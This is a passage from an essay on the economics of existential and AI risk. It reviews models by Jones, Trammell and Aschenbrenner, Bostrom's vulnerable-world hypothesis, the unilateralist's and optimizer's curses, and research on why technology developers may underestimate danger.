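A gamble that is better than not gambling may still be a bad choice if people could cheaply make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should pay to make it less dangerous.

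Jones starts from the same $10 million value of a life, which implies that a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than American output per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, it would be about 5% of national output each year. He also compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%.

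How much to spend also depends on how far spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best policy would be to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%.

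He then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year, and spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them, it was zero, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it.

These results count only people now alive. When Jones adds an equal number of future people and gives each of their lives twice the value, the best amount to spend in the main example rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. The assumptions about effectiveness are guesses, because nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy. In his slides, he says a smaller figure of $100 billion a year for the United States, about a third of 1% of its output, is easy to justify.

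The two papers are compatible if society compares the cutoff with the risk that remains after all worthwhile precautions. A company can't defend a launch just by showing that an informed planner would accept the same risk. The planner would also have spent money on safety that the company has little reason to spend, because most of the harm would fall on others.

### How a small mistake reverses the advice

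Jones calls his hazard rates of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and says he aims to show which considerations matter rather than to decide whether to stop AI. But the difference between the two rates shows how much his results depend on estimates that may be inaccurate.

The planner would use AI only if the hazard rate were below g / 6, where g is the growth rate with AI, because a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. With 10% growth, the limit is about 1.7%. If AI raised growth to only 5%, the limit would be about 0.8%, and the planner would refuse to start at a hazard rate of 1%.

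With logarithmic utility, a planner who believes the hazard rate is 1% will use the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% risk of extinction. If the true rate is 2%, the risk over those 40 years is 55%, and a planner who knew this would never have started. Conversely, a planner who believes the rate is 2% when it is really 1% gives up a gamble that was worth taking by the model's standard.

With a risk aversion of 2, a planner who makes the first mistake uses the AI for only 4.5 years, so the true risk of extinction is about 9% instead of 4%. Caution about wealth limits the damage from a wrong estimate, but the advice still changes at the same hazard rate.

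The planner would not discover the mistake quickly from experience, even if the risk recurred each year. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if the annual risk is 1%, and 82% if it is 2%, so a safe decade would be weak evidence that the planner had been right to start.

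## The view that growth makes societies safer

Jones's planner decides when to stop using a single dangerous technology. Real societies keep growing, and each generation inherits the last one's inventions, including nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens. Economists who think growth makes societies safer accept that it has created dangers so far. They argue that it also makes people want more safety and gives them the money to pay for it, so that the danger eventually falls.

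### Why richer people buy more safety

Charles Jones made the first half of this argument in *Life and Growth* (2016), seven years before his model of AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the 2016 model as one in which inventors can work on ordinary or safety technologies. As in the AI model, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption as people get richer, so safety should take a rising share of their spending.

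Figures from Jones's later work show how strong this effect can be. If a person consumes $40,000 a year, values a year of life at six times that and has a risk aversion of 2, they would give up about 6% of their consumption, or $2,300, to avoid a 1% chance of losing the year. If they consumed twice as much, they would give up about 12%, or $9,200. With logarithmic utility, doubling their consumption would raise the share only from 5.8% to 6.5%.

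*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* concludes that such models fit the data, and that societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth. But people could spend more on safety every year and still be in more danger if new technologies added risk faster than the spending removed it.

### The area under the risk curve

Leopold Aschenbrenner compared those two speeds in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a draft he wrote as a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He later rewrote it with Philip Trammell, the economist who had supervised him.

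*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model that contains no economics. The hazard rate, which is the risk of existential catastrophe per year, depends only on how advanced technology is. The area under the hazard curve, which plots this rate over time, is the cumulative risk, X. The chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−X). For example, a hazard rate of 0.1% a year for 100 years gives an area of 0.1 and about a 90% chance of survival.

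Suppose that humanity has to pass through three levels of technology before it reaches one that is safe, and compare the usual speed with double speed:

| Technology level | Hazard rate per year | Area at usual speed (50 years per level) | Area at double speed (25 years per level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Second | 0.4% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 0.30 | 0.15 |
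| Chance of survival | | 74% | 86% |

Moving twice as fast halves the time spent at every level, so it halves the total risk. But it raises the chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years from 5% to 12%, because the dangerous second level arrives sooner. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in this model concern for the short term can justify slowing down, whereas people usually justify it by concern for the distant future.

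If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly, the area under its curve is infinite and a catastrophe is certain eventually. Speeding up temporarily doesn't change that. So moving faster along a fixed path either shrinks the area or leaves it infinite.

Stopping growth keeps the hazard rate where it is. If that rate were 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 state. The hazard rate might then be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

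A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument fails if the peak of the curve is high enough. In the fixed-path model it doesn't, because doubling the speed halves the area under the peak, whatever its height. The suspicion is justified if faster growth raises the peak, for instance by leaving less time to prepare for it. Slower growth also has some value when catastrophe is eventually certain, because it can delay the catastrophe. A society that stays at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year lasts 1,000 years on average, while one that moves on to a permanent 0.5% lasts only 200.

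### How a planner bends the curve

Nothing in the fixed-path model explains why the hazard rate would ever come down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can trade consumption for safety:

consumption = A × x

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they spent nothing on safety, and x is the share of that amount they do consume. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger, α describes how strongly technology raises the hazard rate, and β describes how strongly giving up consumption for safety reduces it. If α is 1, β is 2, and people consume everything they can, doubling A doubles the hazard rate. If they instead keep their old level of consumption and spend the whole gain on safety, the hazard rate halves.

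A poor society's planner spends nothing on safety, because people need the consumption and have less to lose. The hazard rate rises with technology until the planner finds it worthwhile to give up some consumption for safety, and in the long run the rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

Risk aversion determines whether the hazard rate falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. The planner gives up consumption until the welfare from consuming 1% more equals the damage done by the extra danger, which is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of the future. If risk aversion is above 1, the welfare from another 1% shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The planner therefore has to keep lowering the hazard rate, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If risk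 aversion is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls too slowly to keep the area under its curve finite. If it is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a permanent level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several estimates that put risk aversion above 1.

They simulate the model with 2% growth, a risk aversion of 1.5 and a hazard rate today of 0.1% a year. The hazard rate peaks in about 25 years at just under 0.2%, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of growth would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a small gain compared with the 35% chance of catastrophe.

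The formulas also imply that, in the long run, consumption under the planner's policy grows by 0.8% a year instead of 2%. The share of output that people consume halves roughly every 58 years, so eventually nearly all output goes to safety. Even so, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year. It therefore takes about 170 years to halve, and much of the danger lies centuries ahead.

Actual spending is far below that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this leaves out most of the real sacrifice, such as the output people forgo because of regulation. They also note that the idea of a man-made existential catastrophe hardly existed 300 years ago, so the share has at least risen.

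Their conclusion has become more careful over time. In the 2019 draft, faster growth raised the danger at first but improved humanity's chances in the long run, although catastrophe could be unavoidable if a bigger economy was much more dangerous and research quickly became harder. Aschenbrenner made the case more boldly in an essay the next year, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted under the headline *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020). By 2024, they no longer modeled where growth came from, and they claimed that speeding up all technology together typically lowers the risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's working paper from that year gives the same two reasons as the later draft: less time spent at each level of technology and more willingness to pay for safety.

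In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and more safety. Growth could still be too fast, so someone who accepts the claim could welcome 3% growth and still fear the 10% that Jones imagines with AI.

### When safety has its own timetable

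The fixed-path argument assumes that everything speeds up together, including vaccines, treaties and other protections. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which only the dangerous part speeds up. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time and a higher k means faster growth. Safety measures improve on their own schedule, multiplying the danger by (1 + t)^(−2). The hazard rate is the product of the two, (1 + t)^(k − 2), and the area under its curve is 1 / (1 − k) if k is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

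| k | Cumulative risk by t = 99 | Cumulative risk forever | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1.5 | 18 | Infinite | 0% |

At k = 0.5, technology makes the world more dangerous, but safety measures improve faster, so the hazard rate falls quickly enough for some chance of survival. At k = 1.5, the hazard rate still falls, but too slowly. Catastrophe is certain, and the safest choice is not to grow at all. If the hazard rate were a hundred times lower throughout, the cumulative risk would be 0.02 at k = 0.5 but still infinite at k = 1.5.

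Much of the debate about AI is over which of these pictures fits. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration*, whose full title calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk", draws on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work. But their result concerns balanced acceleration, and they write that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down research in general. Speeding up AI alone is closer to the counterexample, unless AI speeds up safety research just as much.

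A commenter on the 2019 draft, riceissa, raised this problem early. They cited Wei Dai's argument that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and gets less effort, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people. If either argument is right, slower growth would give safety research time to catch up.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the effect of such a delay. An AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI along the same path and at the same speed as it would have without the delay. Because its computing power grew in the meantime, capability research needs a smaller share, and the company can keep doing more safety research as it develops AI. In Gan's main scenario, a delay of at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is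 only just productive enough to keep the monthly risk under a cap.

Gan based the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the 8% is only an illustration. But the example shows that the delay helps because of how the company uses the time.

### The danger of having a technology and the danger of inventing it

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about what they call state risk, the danger of being at a certain level of technology. A stockpile of nuclear warheads is dangerous every year it exists, so the less time people spend in that condition, the better. Transition risk, which arises only when people invent something, is the danger of getting to a new level, as when a laboratory experiments with a new virus or a company first switches on an AI whose abilities nobody knows.

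Suppose the future holds 100 inventions, each with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is about 10% whether people make them over a century or in a decade, but stopping after the first 50 would avoid about half of it. Jones included a similar case in *Life and Growth* and called it Russian roulette.

Faster invention can also increase risk, for example if researchers have no time to learn from one experiment before they start the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard rate as proportional to the speed of invention raised to a power, ζ. If policy stays the same, doubling the speed multiplies the total transition risk by 2^(ζ − 1), so the total stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2. A planner who expects a richer future takes more precautions now, which widens the range of cases in which faster growth is safer, but faster growth could still raise or lower the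 overall risk.

How much this weakens the view depends on how much of today's danger is state risk. In a 2020 exchange in the comments on Aschenbrenner's draft, riceissa took Ord's estimate of about a 19% chance of a man-made existential catastrophe in the next 100 years and guessed that halting growth would cut it to between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell replied that most of Ord's figure comes from technologies that do not exist yet. He guessed that if the hazard rate at the time was 1% per century, most of it came from existing nuclear stockpiles, climate instability and the like, so halting growth would lower it only to about 0.8%.

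The two estimates measure different things and can both be right. A halt might barely change the danger this year and still prevent most of the danger later in the century. But it cannot make the world safe forever, since even a risk of 1% per century adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over 10,000 years. A halt therefore looks best as a temporary measure, while people work to reduce the remaining danger.

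Both kinds of danger matter for AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same distinction and attributes half of the danger to state risk. Slower development means more time with each risky system, but it also gives safety research more time before the next one arrives. Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous the systems are and how productive the research is. Gan writes that nobody has measured how productive the research is.

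### Whether societies behave like the planner

According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's early model the best argument that the present danger is temporary. He objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. If so, a society could spend less on consumption without becoming safer.

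Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe they have answered Thorstad's worry with their newer model, and formally they have, since technology now raises the hazard rate directly. But the model works only if β is greater than α, meaning that people can always lower the danger by spending the gains from new technology on safety. If α were 2 and β were 1.5, doubling technology and spending the whole gain on safety would still raise the hazard rate by 41%. An invention that let any small group kill everyone might have this effect. Whether Thorstad is right to worry then depends on the sizes of α and β, and not on wealth alone.

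Another objection is that the model assumes a planner acting for the whole world, when no such planner is in charge. Carl Shulman, who also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argues that this assumption removes nearly all of the problem. A forum user called Buck quoted his argument in a comment on the 2019 draft. Such a planner would spend nothing on detonating nuclear weapons in war, so there would be no arsenals. Governments build them because they fear being conquered, and they can still fear that however rich they become.

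A government that cares only about its own citizens will plausibly still spend more to protect them as they get richer, at least on things a country can do alone, such as detecting new diseases early. This is much less convincing in a race. Wealth gives each side more to lose in a catastrophe, but in Tan's model that loss does not affect a side's decision when its rival is going to deploy anyway. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves make an exception for "sufficiently extreme policy failures", and a race between nuclear powers or AI companies might well be one.

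People may also become less willing to invest in the future when they learn how uncertain it is. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a person's own risk of dying with the risk of human extinction. A purely selfish person treats the two alike, but someone who cares about their descendants can expect them to live on after an ordinary death and not after extinction. Extinction risk therefore makes even unselfish people more impatient, and the paper concludes that the greater the threat, the weaker the incentive to prevent it.

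That conclusion depends on what people can do about the threat. Suppose a society faces a constant risk of extinction and discounts the future by 2% a year for other reasons. The whole future is worth about 48 years of present welfare if the risk is 0.1% a year, but only 25 years if it is 2%. A measure that permanently cuts the annual risk by 0.05 percentage points is worth 1.2 years of welfare at the lower risk and 0.3 at the higher, as Growiec and Prettner would expect. But a measure that permanently halves the risk is worth 1.2 years at the lower risk and 8.3 at the higher. *The Economics of p(doom)*, also by Growiec and Prettner, finds that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction.

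Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner already allows for the chance that the future never comes, so this paradox does not overturn their result. Impatience in general does much more damage. Growiec and Prettner cite experiments in which people discount the future by about 33% a year on average, compared with about 5% in models of whole economies. Putting these rates into the formulas behind the simulation, which used 2%, gives roughly the following:

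| Discount rate | Years until the hazard rate peaks | Hazard rate at the peak | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 0.2% | 65% |
| 5% | 54 | 0.3% | 44% |
| 33% | 113 | 1.0% | 6% |

The hazard rate still rises and then falls in every row, but an impatient society waits so long to act that it probably doesn't survive. Governments may be more patient than people in experiments, though politicians who face an election every few years have reasons not to be.

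The planner also knows exactly how dangerous technology is. This matters because wealth makes people willing to pay for protection only against the dangers they believe in. If the planner believed the danger to be a tenth of its true size and never found out, the first sacrifices would come about 70 years later, and the chance of survival would fall from 65% to about 13%.

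## The view that catastrophe would come from honest mistakes

The planner who underestimated the danger had no rivals, sought no private profit and cared about the whole future, but humanity still probably didn't survive. According to the fifth view, a catastrophe would most likely happen because someone sincerely weighed the benefit against the risk, underestimated the risk and went ahead.

For this view to hold, there must be a reason why underestimates of danger in particular lead to action. Someone who overestimates a danger also makes a mistake, but the result is that they give up a safe technology, which may lead to deaths but doesn't end humanity. One possibility is that nobody has any warning of the danger. Another is that some people see it, but the decision falls to others who don't see it or don't want to.

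### Dangers that stay hidden until use

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom argues that nobody has drawn one yet because of luck rather than care, and that people can't un-invent a technology.

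His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that would almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world had far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade, so the hypothesis covers much more than existential risk.

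Most of his black balls involve motives that earlier sections described. A weapon might become so easy to make that the few people who want mass destruction could cause it, governments might find striking first too tempting, or millions of people might each do a little damage for their own convenience.

The exception is what Bostrom calls a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology with a hidden risk that leads to devastation by accident. He counts the devastation as an accident only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the harms.

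Few examples meet this definition. Before the first atomic test, scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom imagines that this calculation had contained an error like the one behind the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which was 2.5 times as powerful as predicted. Even this imaginary disaster might have been partly the result of a race, rather than purely an accident. If the scientists had found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years to rule it out, they might still have tested the bomb for fear that Germany would get one first.

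Bostrom's clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this risk and found it negligible. Bostrom thinks that such a disaster would be far more likely to come from a hidden flaw in their analysis than from extraordinarily bad luck.

An example with invented numbers shows why such flaws matter. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet. If one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious flaw, and the true danger in those cases averages one in 10,000, the overall chance is about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the calculated figure, and a more precise calculation wouldn't reduce it. A second calculation by a separate team would help a great deal, but only if the two teams were unlikely to make the same mistake.

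Unlike the incentive views, the honest-mistake view implies that a single world laboratory with no competitors or shareholders would be just as exposed to catastrophe as a company in a race. Its staff would not see the danger, so they would go ahead without fear for themselves or their families. Neither liability nor a treaty against racing would stop them unless it also gave them time to discover the danger.

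Many researchers have publicly warned about the danger from advanced AI, so it is not hidden in this sense. Details could still be hidden, such as which system will be the first that people can't control. But much of the argument about AI is between people who have heard the same warnings and disagree, which creates a different problem when any one of them can act alone.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

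Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that good intentions offer little protection when several actors can each launch a project that affects everyone. They imagine actors who all want only what is best for everyone. Each independently estimates the project's value and launches it if the estimate is above zero. Random errors make each estimate as likely to be too high as too low.

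If the project is harmful, it goes ahead when even one actor overestimates it badly enough. Let w be the project's true value, N the number of actors and F(x) the chance that an actor's error is below x. All the actors correctly reject a harmful project with probability F(−w)^N, so the chance that somebody launches it is

1 − F(−w)^N

The following table assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and measures the project's value in standard errors, the typical size of a mistake:

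| True value of the project | 1 actor | 5 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | Nearly 100% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 13% |

In the first row, each actor has an 84% chance of judging the project correctly. With five actors, the chance that all of them do so is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one makes a mistake. The risk is higher even though the average actor is no more optimistic than before, because the most optimistic actor makes the decision.

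The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in economics, where the winner of an auction has often paid too much. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that the losing bidders, who may include everyone in the world with an interest in the item, all valued it less. In the unilateralist's curse, the person who acts has likewise made the highest estimate of the action's value, but everyone suffers the consequences.

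One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but hadn't. The rabbit population exploded and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse can affect even very harmful projects. The chance of a mistake falls quickly down the table, but the table measures harm relative to the size of people's errors, and errors about extinction can be huge. If one developer puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 5%, their estimates of the expected loss differ by a factor of 50. A technology could therefore be disastrous in absolute terms and still belong in the first row, where mistakes are most likely.

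### How actors could avoid the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group as a whole no longer launches too many projects. They call this the principle of conformity and describe several ways to follow it.

The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. This can fail because people often still disagree after a full discussion, and because the evidence may be dangerous to share, as with the recipe for a virus.

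An actor who can't talk to the others can correct for the curse privately. Careful bidders at an auction offer less than their own estimate, because they know they will win only if everyone else's estimate is lower. Similarly, an actor can ask what a project is probably worth if nobody else thinks it worth launching. If the true values of projects also vary around zero, by about as much as the errors do, four actors should each launch a project only if they estimate its value at 1 or more. This cuts the chance that somebody launches a project with a true value of −1 from 50% to 9%, while one with a true value of +1 still has a 94% chance of going ahead.

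To set this threshold, the actors need to know how many others could act and how large their errors tend to be. Even with that information, few people could do the calculation, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that it will often be impractical.

A simpler method is to let the group decide and obey its decision without having to agree with it, which they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as leaving the choice to the tallest person. The next table compares several rules for five actors with independent errors:

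| Rule | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can launch it | 58% | More than 99.9% |
| The tallest actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority must approve | 3% | 97% |
| The average estimate must be above zero | 1% | 99% |
| Everyone must approve | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting works well here, but somebody has to decide who may vote. Two of the three companies able to build a project might support it while millions of people who would bear the risk oppose it. An actor might also vote and then ignore the result. Actors who can't hold a vote could choose to act only if they expect a majority would approve, though people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

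Existing laws can serve the same purpose without a special vote, but they mostly apply only within national borders. If every country decides for itself, the same problem arises between countries, and the one with the most favourable opinion of the technology goes first.

All these rules work best when the actors make different mistakes. If half the variance in their errors came from something they share, such as a textbook or a misleading test, even a vote among thousands of people would approve a project worth −1 about 8% of the time. A common bias is worse, because if all five actors tended to overestimate the project by 2, a majority would approve it 97% of the time.

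Requiring everyone's approval creates the opposite problem, because a single pessimist can block a good project. A project worth +1 fails 58% of the time under this rule, as often as a project worth −1 succeeds when anyone can launch it. Bostrom and his co-authors treat both as forms of the unilateralist's curse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example of blocking. A treaty to slow down AI could have the same problem if it needed every capable country's signature. A rule that lets anyone build a dangerous system but requires everyone to agree before stopping it would lead to both kinds of mistake.

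Their critics doubt that acting alone is usually harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes the original paper's admission that history doesn't clearly support its principle, since much progress came from people who defied everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have objected. But the original paper also suggests that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies suppressed independent thought so strongly that the curse could have been a useful counterweight, whereas modern science rewards whoever is first and original.

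The benefits of past defiance are also a poor guide to decisions that risk extinction. Leaking a document or publishing an unpopular theory can do great good and only limited harm. A society can therefore tolerate many mistakes of this kind for the sake of a few successes, but not when a single mistake could end humanity.

Both the unilateralist's curse and a race become more dangerous as the number of builders grows, so the number of builders doesn't show which one is happening. Rivals in a race deploy because they expect someone else to, while the other actors in Bostrom's model of the curse have nothing to gain by acting and disagree with whoever does. In the race model that Bostrom wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, teams can become less careful when they know more about one another's capabilities. Under the curse, sharing evidence about the project itself tends to make a mistake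 less likely.

### Why builders tend to be optimists

Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledge another flaw in a vote among the people able to build a technology. It would leave out people who could have developed the necessary skills but decided early on that the project was a bad idea and did something else, so it would overrepresent people who approve.

A similar bias can arise within a single organization when it chooses between several options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option that looks best will probably turn out worse than expected, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average shortfall is about 2, according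 to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better. In their 2007 correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler report that if the true values are one standard error apart, the decision-maker picks the best of three options 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave this disappointment as 0.22 because of a programming error. If the true values are three standard errors apart, the average disappointment is 0.07.

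The design that looks best is still the sensible choice among several designs, but comparing it with building nothing is dangerous. Suppose a company examines three designs, each of which is really half a standard error worse than building nothing. Any one design has a 31% chance of wrongly looking worthwhile, but the chance that at least one of the three will is 67%. A company that keeps looking until it finds a design that seems safe enough can therefore fall into the unilateralist's curse even when it is the only actor.

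Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, reaches a similar result from different assumptions. In his model, people start with differing beliefs, and each chooses the action they think is most likely to succeed. They are therefore more likely to choose an action whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate.

Suppose two AI companies can choose among three designs, each with a 70% chance of being safe. Their estimates of each design's chance vary around the truth by about ten percentage points. Each company picks the design it rates safest, and on average gives it a 78.5% chance of being safe. Its estimate for the rival's choice averages only 70%, because the rival chose using different estimates. Both companies therefore tend to believe their own system is safer, although all the designs are equally safe.

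This could lead players who are neither vain nor dishonest to hold the beliefs behind the "saviour premium" in Tan's theory of the AI race, in which a player deploys early to protect everyone from a rival's worse system. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, as in the earlier example, a difference of 8.5 percentage points would add 85 to the gain from going first, far more than the prize of 10.

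The two kinds of optimism need different remedies. Smith and Winkler's decision-maker has noisy estimates and can correct them by moving each one towards the typical value for options of that kind. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway. A good analyst would accept this advice, but Van den Steen's decision-makers would see nothing to correct, because each thinks the others started from the wrong beliefs. An outsider can tell that they are too optimistic on average, but none of them has a reason to think this applies to them.

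Van den Steen also finds that such people tend to credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside causes. If developers do the same, they may learn less than they should from a minor accident. They might blame a near miss on a badly configured test rather than see it as evidence against the design.

### Whether AI developers are unusually optimistic

The same process can operate through people's choice of job. Suppose five groups of 100 researchers put the risk from a technology at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Their average estimate is about 17%. If only those with estimates below 10% are willing to work on the technology, the people who build it will have an average estimate of 3%, even though their employer hasn't persuaded or paid anyone to change their mind.

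Companies may strengthen this effect by hiring people who agree with them. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, argues that shared beliefs arise when firms screen applicants, applicants choose firms that suit them, and colleagues learn from the same experience. He expects the effect to be strongest in older and more successful firms where employees make important decisions and the manager holds strong beliefs. Shared beliefs can persist even when staff leave. In an earlier version of the paper, he found that, from an outsider's point of view, firms put too much effort into making their staff think alike.

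Groups formed in this way may also discount warnings from outside. In Suen's *Mutual Admiration Clubs* (2008), people look for well-informed companions but have to use their own beliefs to judge who is well informed. They therefore join people who already agree with them, and each group thinks it knows more than the others. The same would apply to a group of AI critics.

AI company heads Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned risk figures above the median in the 2023 survey, which doesn't fit the simplest version of this argument. If leaders were the people least worried about AI, their estimates should be lower than those of ordinary researchers. The comparison is rough, because it relies on three men's remarks in interviews and they may have had different outcomes in mind. The survey's mean was also within the range of their figures.

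However, leaders could be optimistic about their own company rather than about AI. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous but trusts their company to handle it better than others has a strong reason to build it. Jacob Coxon says this attitude is more typical of Anthropic than of OpenAI, so the prevailing beliefs may differ between companies. His resignation also shows how sorting by belief continues after people are hired. When a company loses its most worried employees, its staff become more confident on average, even if nobody who stays changes their mind.

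A better test would be to ask AI developers and researchers with similar training who work elsewhere the same questions, with separate questions about the total risk and the risk from the developer's own company. Surveying researchers before they chose their jobs could also show whether optimists join AI companies, in which case the difference would already exist, or people become optimistic after joining. If money or competition were the only influence, developers and outsiders with the same evidence would give the same risk estimates and differ only in how they acted on them.

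The historical record can mislead people too, because it contains mostly projects that somebody approved. Jehiel's *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (2018) models investors who judge a new idea by how similar projects turned out. They can't see the ideas that earlier investors rejected, so the record looks too good and they invest too much. Investors who understand the problem make it worse for the others, because they carry out only good projects, which improves the visible record further. By the same logic, the good results of careful builders could lead less careful ones to think a dangerous field is safe.

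### Denial that spreads

People may also underestimate a danger because they don't want it to be real. Mayraz's *Priors and Desires* presents a theory in which people's beliefs depend partly on what they want to be true. If so, a developer's estimate of the risk could fall after they received shares in the company, even though they had learned nothing new about the technology.

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) explains why some wishful thinking could benefit the person who does it. People enjoy looking forward to a good future, so optimism is immediately rewarding. Being slightly too optimistic brings most of this pleasure and hardly affects decisions, but large errors lead to harmful mistakes.

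For example, suppose the true risk is 10%, and someone gains one unit of comfort for each percentage point by which they underestimate it. The resulting bad decisions harm them by 0.1 units times the square of the error. An error of one point brings 1 unit of comfort and 0.1 of harm, an error of five brings 5 and 2.5, and an error of ten brings 10 and 10, so they are best off believing the risk is 5%. But if nine-tenths of the harm falls on strangers, they are best off believing there is no risk.

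Brunnermeier and Parker don't discuss extinction, but their reasoning suggests that externalities affect beliefs as well as choices. The user in Katja Grace's example, who adds about one in a billion to the risk by hiring an AI lawyer, loses almost nothing by wrongly thinking the lawyer is safe. Private gain and mistaken belief can therefore be part of the same explanation.

The economist Roland Bénabou extended this idea to groups in *Groupthink* (2013). In his model, the members of a group all receive the same bad news about a joint project, and each can accept it or deny it. He found that one member's denial makes the others more likely to deny the news if it leaves them worse off, and less likely if it leaves them better off.

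The reason is that people have more to dread when their colleagues ignore a problem. Suppose the two members of a project receive bad news. Each expects to lose 10 if the other faces the news, and 20 if the other ignores it and carries on. Facing the news causes each member dread equal to half the expected loss. Ignoring it avoids the dread but leads to bad decisions and a loss of 8.

| | Dread from facing the news | Cost of ignoring it | Better choice |
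|---|---|---|---|
| The other member faces it | 5 | 8 | Face it |
| The other member ignores it | 10 | 8 | Ignore it |

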